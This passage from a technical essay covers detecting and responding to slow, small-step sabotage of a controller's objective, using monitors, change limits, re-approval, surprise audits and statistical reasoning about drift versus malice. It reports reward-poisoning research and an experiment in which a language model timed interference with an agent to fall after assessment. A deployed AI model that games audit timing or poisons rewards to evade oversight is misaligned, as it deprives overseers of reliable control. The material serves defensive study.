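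In a live test with 48 runs of 24 tasks, this monitor reduced violations of security goals from 12.00 to 3.81 per run. A similar monitor tuned to a single failure rate allowed 4.71. Neither raised an alarm in 48 runs without interference. But stopping early also cut the number of tasks completed per run from 24.00 to 12.21. At the old rate, that many tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so most of the improvement came from completing fewer tasks.

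The guarantee also requires outcome records that the adversary cannot alter, and it covers only failures above the reference rate. If honest systems fail on 5% of days and the operator sets the reference at 10% to be safe, an adversary can cause about 18 additional failures a year before the bound applies. The guarantee does not protect against a single catastrophic failure.

### Rewards that resist small corruption

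Some learning problems are hard to corrupt slowly. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* analyses linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next are linear functions of a fixed list of features. Because actions share features, an attacker who makes one action look worse also changes how others look. The paper introduces an optimization test for whether false rewards could make a chosen harmful policy look best without changing that policy's own rewards.

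If they can, the corruption needed per training episode falls towards zero as training continues. Otherwise, the total corruption has to grow in proportion to the length of training, even against a learner with no special defences. This corruption is easier to detect, because the total that can stay hidden grows only with the square root of time. The operator would need an independent record of the true rewards, and would find the corruption most easily if it mostly shifted rewards in the same direction.

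The researchers checked the predictions on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. Where their test predicted vulnerability, the attack taught the learner the harmful policy in 97% to 100% of environments. Where it predicted robustness, the attack still succeeded in 7% to 12%. The test considers one harmful policy at a time, and it could classify the same task as vulnerable or robust depending on how the software approximated the task. A designer could use the test to compare candidate reward systems, but shouldn't rely on it as the only protection.

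### Limiting total change

The most direct defence is a hard limit on how far settings can move from the approved baseline. Suppose the controller rejects any setting that takes q/r more than 10% below its approved value. It would then accept the first five 2% cuts and reject the sixth. With the usual heat loss, the room can then be at most about 0.05 degrees (0.36 standard deviations) colder than at the baseline.

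A hard limit on size doesn't limit duration. At 0.36 standard deviations, a year of undetected harm would total 131 standard-deviation-days, more than double the 58 that the best statistical test would let through. The hard limit is stricter for roughly the first ten weeks, and the test is stricter after that, so an operator who uses both gets the benefit of whichever is lower. A limit on the change per month would also supply the maximum drift rate that Nagaraj's inspection formula requires.

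The limit delays honest engineers. If the price of heating doubles and they want to double r, they have to wait for someone with more authority to approve the change, and money is wasted on heating the room in the meantime. A wide limit avoids most of these delays but permits more harm. The limit also has to cover every setting with the same effect as r, and someone other than the tuner has to control it. It works poorly for learned parameters, where the operator would have to limit changes in the system's answers to reference scenarios instead.

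### Scheduled re-approval

Each re-approval moves the centre of the permitted range, so small concessions can add up across reviews, as they can under the NRC's rule on radiation doses. Reviewers therefore need to look further back than the latest approved version.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this problem, which drug regulators call bio-creep. Diagnostic software received a series of updates, and each could pass if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) and made neither more than five percentage points worse. In one simulation, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the two measures switched roles with each update. After two updates, both were 1.25 points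 worse. A policy that compared each update with the latest approved version consistently allowed the software to deteriorate.

Comparing each update only with the original version failed in a different way. In a second simulation, the updates first improved the software, then alternately worsened and improved it. After the early improvements, the original was so easy to beat that this policy performed much like approving everything. Feng and colleagues controlled the deterioration by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

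That protection slows down good changes. In the second simulation, the policy of comparing with only the latest version had the best average performance because its statistical tests were less strict. The stricter policies also assume a stable population of patients. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. For a controller whose goals legitimately change, reviewers also have to decide which old versions are still a fair comparison, since a version tuned when heating was cheap is a poor standard once heating is expensive.

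Evidence for re-approval should come from sources the tuner cannot influence, such as a second thermometer, the utility's meter or secret reference scenarios. Independent evidence requires paying for instruments and staff time, and reviewers need enough expertise to question the engineers who know the system best.

### Unannounced audits

An audit on a known date leaves time to prepare for it. Singh tested how much a vague idea of the timing matters. A language model decided when to interfere with an agent, without being told when the assessment ended. It received hints about the timing that were either right 80% of the time or random. There were 2.07 violations after approval per eight tasks with the informative hints, compared with 1.41 with the random ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because some runs had missing outcomes. When Singh counted all of these against the finding, the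 difference shrank to 0.28 and could have been zero. A new set of 46 comparisons with no missing outcomes gave a difference of 0.93.

Surprise audits can let more harm go undetected. If the operator picks one random day in each quarter, two audits can be almost six months apart. The most harm that could build up unseen between them is then about 41 standard-deviation-days, compared with 29 for audits exactly three months apart. Completely random dates would be even less predictable but could leave much longer gaps. A deep audit also interrupts work, because auditors have to read settings directly from the controller, recalibrate instruments and run the secret scenarios. Few people should know the date, and those who tune the controller should not be among them.

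### Several unlike detectors

Helm and colleagues suggest running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM test together, because one may catch slow sabotage that the other misses. If both use the same rolling reference, though, they share its main weakness. Combining detectors works better when they use different evidence. For the room, an operator could combine a CUSUM test of the independent thermometer, a comparison of commands with the approved controller, and an e-process that tests whether the logged edits lean in one direction. Of these, only the first would catch a false reading from the controller's thermometer.

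Each additional detector adds false alarms, and raising the thresholds to compensate delays detection, as it does in a plant with many charts.

Tightening a single detector involves the same trade-off between undetected harm and false alarms, though the first reductions in its threshold may add few false alarms. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) examined 1,000 randomly generated control systems whose sensors an attacker could falsify. The worst undetected error fell linearly with the alarm threshold. In many of the systems, the threshold could be lowered to 75% of the level that guarantees no false alarms without causing many. An operator can check whether a detector's threshold can be lowered in the same way by replaying known good data through it at several thresholds and counting the false alarms.

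## Judging whether a series of changes is sabotage and responding

When an alarm sounds, the operator knows that something has changed but not whether anyone meant harm. The operator still has to rule out innocent drift within the organisation, which also produces a long run of small changes in one direction, each with a sensible reason.

### How honest organisations drift

People usually have several acceptable ways to do a job, and they keep adjusting how they do it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, compares these adjustments to the random motion of gas molecules. The motion takes on a direction because managers push for lower costs and workers look for less effort. Together, these pressures move the work towards the limit of what is safe, although nobody intends it.

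Backup protections hide this movement, because when a plant has several, weakening one has no visible effect and the person who weakened it gets no warning. How far one person can safely go also depends on what other people have already given up. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people in different parts of the shipping business had made separate decisions about its load, passengers and schedule, and were unlikely to see how these combined. Rasmussen concludes from court reports on this and other disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, that cost pressure had moved whole organisations towards an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a simulated organisation under pressure to perform better. This result shows that the explanation is coherent, but it doesn't establish how often it is true.

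The sociologist Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* traces nearly ten years of NASA's decisions about the space shuttle's rocket boosters. One of these boosters failed in 1986 and destroyed *Challenger* with seven astronauts aboard. Boosters had often come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then found a cause, fixed it and reclassified the risk as acceptable. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Engineers judged the next incident against this wider standard, in effect a rolling reference. Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*.

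Vaughan found that the supposed violations before the Challenger disaster had followed NASA's rules, and concluded that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. The accepted explanation had been that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan also quotes Wilensky's earlier warning about critics who see "diabolical plots where there is only drift".

If a series of changes is drift caused by cost pressure, similar changes should appear under other authors, on other shifts and at other sites, because the pressure affects many people. The changes should also save somebody money or work. A series that appears at only one site and saves nothing is harder to explain as drift. But evidence of drift does not rule out sabotage, because both can be present at once.

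### Tests on the series of edits

The auditor should begin with checks that take minutes and don't require accusing anyone. For example, the auditor can check whether the log has an entry for every difference between the approved baseline and the running configuration. A missing entry could still be due to a supplier's update or an emergency repair that somebody forgot to record.

Next, the auditor measures the total distance from the approved baseline, preferably as an effect on the process, because most managers can judge "the room is 0.4 degrees colder" much more easily than "the weight q has fallen by half". If the total effect is trivial, the organisation can correct or re-approve the settings without a longer inquiry.

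Third, the auditor should check the direction of the edits, classifying each by its effect because lowering q and raising r both weaken the heating. Suppose 15 of the 18 edits in a log weaken the heating. If each edit were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 15 or more in that direction would be 988 in 262,144, or about 0.4%.

This figure is easy to overrate, because honest edits are rarely like coin tosses:

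- If rising energy prices give every honest edit a 70% chance of weakening the heating, 15 or more out of 18 will do so about 16% of the time.
- If the edits came in six projects of three, and all three edits in a project went the same way, there were really only six decisions. The chance of five or more going one way is 11%.
- If the auditor checks 100 unrelated settings, the chance that at least one leans this far in the harmful direction is 31%, even when every edit is random.

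The size of the changes matters as well as their direction. Fifteen cuts of 2% and three increases of 10% almost cancel out, leaving the weight less than 2% below where it started. All thirty-four changes to q were cuts, which would happen about once in 17 billion series if increases and cuts were equally likely, but rising heating prices could also explain this pattern.

The auditor can then check the stated reasons against records. If an engineer justified a change by predicting that the heater would switch less often, the controller's records will show whether it did. One failed prediction is normal, since honest engineers are often too optimistic. A reason that was false when the engineer gave it is more serious, such as a price increase that never happened or a repair that the maintenance department has no record of. Accurate reasons do not establish whether the changes were sabotage,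 because under honest drift each change usually does save a little money or effort.

### Replaying the approved objective

A replay estimates what would have happened if nobody had changed the objective. The auditor uses the recorded weather to run two simulations of the room, one with the approved controller and one with the current controller. The room temperatures need to be simulated too, because the recorded ones resulted from the current controller's actions. The approved controller would have heated more, so the next reading would have been warmer.

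The simulation of the current controller should reproduce what happened in the room. If it does not, the model of the room is wrong, and the simulation of the approved controller is no more reliable.

The auditor should compare the controllers on outcomes that the organisation cares about and can measure independently, such as the room's temperature and the energy bill. Scoring them by either controller's objective would not show which is better, because each controller tends to win on its own objective.

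The replay would show that the thirty-four cuts made the room 0.41 degrees colder. The simple model used so far has a fixed heat loss, but a real room loses less heat when it is colder. If it is 6 degrees outside, a room at 19.6 degrees loses about 3% less heat than one at 20 degrees. On a heating bill of €10,000, the cuts would have saved about €300. If the log entries listed an expected saving of 10%, that figure was wrong, whether or not their author believed it.

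The auditor should run the replay with both the old prices and the current ones. If the approved objective does better only at the old prices, the changes look like sensible retuning. If it does better at both, the changes were probably harmful, but they could have been an honest mistake. Reversing the changes one at a time, or in groups, can show which did most of the damage. The result may depend on the order in which they are reversed, because one change can alter the effect of another.

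The operator can compare the controllers on the live system, without relying on a simulation, by running the approved one for a week and the current one the next, provided that the old settings are still safe. If days are independent and vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 degrees, the difference between the two weekly averages has a standard error of about 0.08 degrees, about a fifth of the expected difference of 0.41 degrees. Real days are correlated and the weather changes, so it is better to alternate several times.

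### Authors, approvers and beneficiaries

The auditor should look at who made the changes only after these checks. Statisticians have studied a similar problem in hospital cases where an unusual number of patients die while a particular nurse is on duty. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that investigators in most murder cases know that there was a murder. In the hospital cases, as in suspected slow sabotage, they also have to decide whether any crime took place.

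The American nurse Jane Bolding was the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted Bolding, finding that the statistics showed she was present but did not link her to a criminal act.

Workload can produce a cluster like this. At one hospital, most deaths occurred in the morning, when most nurses were on duty, so most full-time nurses had more deaths during their shifts than outside them. In a plant, the best engineer may get the most troublesome control loops. If J. Meyer wrote 80% of all edits at the site, we would expect Meyer to have written about 14 of any 18 edits, so finding Meyer's name on 15 is very weak evidence of sabotage. The auditor should compare Meyer's edits with other engineers' edits to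 similar equipment.

A cluster can also have a cause that nobody has thought of. Green and colleagues describe an English ward for newborn babies where a rise in deaths aroused suspicion. A statistician identified the date the rise began, and a doctor recognised it as the day the ward had changed its supplier of milk formula. An auditor should likewise list every new supplier, tariff, machine and procedure introduced around the time the series began.

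If the edits cluster around one approver, that person may have colluded or may sign whatever arrives. Asking who gained can help distinguish the two, but most people at a plant benefit from a cost saving. Evidence of concealment or private gain is much stronger. Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered patients, first came under suspicion because unusually many of them died, but the case against him rested on evidence of altered wills, falsified medical records and lethal doses of sedatives.

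Suspicion can also influence how people classify the evidence. After a child died in the care of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, hospital officials identified eight more deaths or resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious. Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some investigators. For a controller, one engineer can remove the names from the log before another judges which edits were harmful.

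### Separating malicious from natural drift by statistics

Machine learning researchers have tried to tell from the data alone whether an attacker caused a change. They use the term *concept drift* for a change in the data that a model learns from, and *adversarial concept drift* when an attacker causes it.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, studied attackers who probe a classifier from outside and then change their behaviour to evade it. The resulting drift affects only the malicious examples and depends on the classifier under attack. Their method uses both facts and needed human labels for less than 6% of the data on average. An insider authorised to edit the objective does not need to probe anything, so neither fact helps the auditor.

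Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, built a detector meant to follow genuine changes and ignore false ones. A small neural network learns to reconstruct recent data, and the detector signals drift when the trend in the network's reconstruction errors changes. To resist false data, the network gives extreme examples less weight and can switch off inputs that look corrupted.

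They tested the detector on twelve data streams, six artificial and six from real sources. In one experiment they gave false labels to 5–25% of the examples. In another they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 false examples each. Their detector ranked first of six on all twelve streams in both experiments, by their measure of robustness. Under the heaviest attacks with inserted blocks, the classifiers that relied on the other five detectors did worse than random guessing.

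These results are weak evidence about a careful insider. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that genuine drift becomes more common over time, while attacks come periodically and make up a small share of the data. Thirty-four permanent cuts, one after another, fit their description of genuine drift better than that of an attack. They also generated all the attacks themselves and measured how accurate a classifier remained, not how often the detector correctly identified malice.

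An ordinary drift alarm is poor evidence that someone has tampered with the data. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared alarms from a common drift detector with the known positions of corrupted training examples. No alarm coincided with a corrupted example when the attack consisted of false labels, and one of 24 did in one test with added noise.

*USAD* (2026) had much more success with images. Its two tests falsely flagged fewer than 10% of batches from a harmless new collection of photographs and detected every batch that the researchers had altered to fool a classifier. Even with a threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless batches, the tests caught almost all the altered ones. According to the paper, the tests can tolerate small natural shifts and still detect larger adversarial ones. They lose that advantage against slow sabotage, because its changes are no larger than the natural ones.

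Engineers can get further by comparing several records of the same event. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis*, do this for software that manages solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. They compare the measurement in the field, the message on the network and the value in the application's log:

| What the records show | Likely cause |
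|---|---|
| All three agree, but the value is abnormal, and the software processes it as expected | Equipment fault |
| The network and log agree, but the field measurement differs | Someone falsified the data on its way to the software |
| All three agree, but a value changes unexpectedly inside the software | Someone corrupted the software's memory |

Ahsan and colleagues tried this on five invented incidents and got four right. In the fifth, a real fault had caused the failure, but an attacker had also slightly altered one message, and the method attributed the whole failure to the attack. An auditor who finds one malicious edit can make the same mistake by assuming it explains all the harm.

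*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses one detector beside the controller and another beside the plant. Faults and tampered signals affect the two detectors differently, at least in the paper's linear model and simulations.

Neither approach covers an authorised edit, because such an edit leaves all these records consistent. Any evidence of malice has to come from the reasons for the edit, the replay and the conduct of the people involved.

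### From an alarm to a probability

Even a good detector produces mostly false accusations if sabotage is rare. Suppose one series of changes in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 80% of malicious series and 5% of honest ones. Of 100,000 series, 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. Therefore only 80 of the 5,075 flagged series, or about 1.6%, are malicious.

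Suppose the auditor then finds independent evidence that is 50 times more likely under sabotage than under honest retuning. A forged calibration certificate would be an example if half of all saboteurs would forge one but only 1% of honest engineers would. The odds of sabotage rise from 80:4,995 to 4,000:4,995, a probability of about 44%, so honest retuning is still slightly more likely despite the strong evidence.

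Both results depend heavily on how common sabotage is:

| Share of series that are malicious | Probability after the alarm | Probability after the further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 7% |

Nobody knows which row is right, so an auditor should report how strongly the evidence favours sabotage and give the final probability under several starting assumptions.

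The auditor also has to compare sabotage with a plausible innocent explanation. Suppose a saboteur would make at least 15 of 18 edits in the harmful direction 95% of the time. Random edits would produce this pattern 0.4% of the time, so it is about 250 times likelier under sabotage. But if honest edits made while energy prices are rising would produce it 16% of the time, it is only about six times likelier under sabotage. Nobody believed the edits were random, so the first comparison makes the evidence for sabotage look much stronger than it is.

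For the same reason, 0.4% is the probability of seeing such a lean if the edits were random, not the probability that the engineer is innocent. Green and colleagues warn that lawyers, judges and jurors often confuse the two.

A thorough search that finds nothing should lower suspicion. If such a search finds supporting evidence in 80% of malicious series and 5% of honest ones, finding none reduces the 1.6% probability to about 0.3%.

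### Why related evidence must not be multiplied

Multiplying the odds by 50 was valid only because the further evidence was independent of the alarm, both among malicious series and among non-malicious ones. A second finding of the same strength, independent of the earlier evidence in the same way, would raise the probability of sabotage from 44% to about 98%.

Suppose instead that the room is cold, the tenants complain, and the controller commands less heat than the approved version would. The lower q causes all three. Once the auditor knows that q has halved, these observations are equally likely whether or not the person who lowered it was honest, so they add no evidence of sabotage. Counting them separately would make the auditor nearly certain of sabotage on the basis of a single fact.

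At de Berk's trial, such an error produced a figure of 1 in 342 million. For each of three hospitals, a criminologist calculated a p-value, the chance of so many incidents on de Berk's shifts if nothing was wrong, and then multiplied the three p-values together. According to Green and colleagues, the model was also unrealistic and the data were biased, and the true figure may have been as high as 1 in 25.

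Unlike the likelihood comparisons above, p-values cannot be combined by multiplying them, even when they are independent. If an engineer has worked at 20 sites and each gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.5, the product is about one in a million, so multiplying would make anyone who has worked at enough sites look guilty.

### Responding in steps

The operator can act before deciding whether the changes are sabotage. Weak evidence is enough to justify some responses, because they require few resources and don't involve accusing anyone.

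| Response | What justifies it | Cost if the changes were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Any credible alarm | A few hours of work |
| Freeze tuning | An alarm that a quick check doesn't explain | Useful changes have to wait |
| Measure independently | The same | Instruments and staff time |
| Run the baseline in parallel | A confirmed change in commands or results | Computing and supervision |
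| Roll back | Harm, whatever its cause | Loss of useful retuning, and a risk if the plant has changed |
| Investigate people | Evidence that drift or error explains poorly | Harm to an innocent person and lost trust |

Investigators need to preserve evidence before changing the system, because restoring the old settings may overwrite the current ones. Someone outside the tuning team should copy the configuration, the logs, the raw readings and any learned parameters, and give hashes of the copies to an outsider.

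A freeze should apply to everyone who tunes the system, to avoid singling anyone out. It still needs an exception for emergencies, perhaps with two people approving each change. If a freeze costs €1,000 and stopping a saboteur would save €100,000, the freeze is worthwhile if the probability of sabotage is above 1%, and that probability was 1.6% based on the alarm alone. The freeze can also produce evidence, because if settings keep changing after everyone has lost permission to change them, as they did at Maroochy after staff reinstalled the software, honest retuning is no longer a plausible explanation.

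Freezing the settings prevents new harm but leaves the room cold. During the freeze, the operator can check the temperature with a separate thermometer. The operator can also run the approved controller in parallel, first on a copy that controls nothing and then, if it is safe, in alternating weeks.

A rollback can be dangerous if the plant has changed since the baseline. For example, if somebody has installed a more powerful heater, the old settings may make the temperature swing. Even in an unchanged room, restoring q in one step would immediately raise the controller's heat demand by 41%. The operator should restore q gradually and keep the current safety limits until someone has checked the old ones. Some edits in the series may also be honest repairs that the plant now needs, so it can be safer to reverse only the edits found to be harmful in the replay.

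The operator should write down the expected result before starting. In this case the room should warm by about 0.41 degrees. If it doesn't, something other than q is also wrong. For a trained policy, the operator has to restore the saved parameters, or retrain the policy if no trustworthy copy exists.

If an AI agent made the edits, the operator can withdraw its permission to tune without damaging anyone's reputation. The auditor can also rerun a copy of the agent on the same records, with and without the documents it had been reading, to see whether it proposes the same cuts, rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

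### Accusing a person

Police arrested de Berk in 2001, and a court sentenced her to life in prison. She was not acquitted until a retrial in 2010 (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*). An engineer who loses a job over honest retuning suffers less, but the damage can still last for years. Colleagues may also decide it is safer to leave a badly tuned controller alone, or to keep a change out of the log.

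The evidence needed for an accusation depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If wrongly accusing an honest engineer is nine times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty one, the probability of guilt should be above 90% before making an accusation. The 44% in the example is well below that, but far more than enough to justify a freeze.

A broken rule is weak evidence of sabotage by itself. Rasmussen observes that people almost never follow work rules to the letter, so after an accident investigators can easily find someone who broke one by following normal practice. Vaughan adds that punishing individuals leaves the conditions that shaped their decisions in place, so if cost pressure caused the drift, the next engineer will face the same pressure.

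Waiting is also risky. If investigators mistake an attack for a fault, they may repair the equipment and leave the attacker with access. The operator can reduce this risk without accusing anyone by replacing passwords, checking suppliers' remote access and requiring a second approver for all tuning. Once the freeze and the rollback have stopped the harm, investigators have less need to hurry and can secure the technical evidence before interviewing people.

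The final report should separate three findings: what changed, whether it caused harm, and whether anyone intended the harm. A log and a comparison with the baseline can show almost conclusively what changed, and replay and independent measurements can support a finding of harm. A finding of intent needs evidence of what a person knew and meant to do, which may not exist. An auditor could reasonably write that thirty-four approved edits halved q between October and June, that they left the room 0.41 degrees colder while reducing heat use by about 3%, and that the evidence does not establish why the engineer made them. Those findings would justify restoring q but not accusing the engineer of sabotage.
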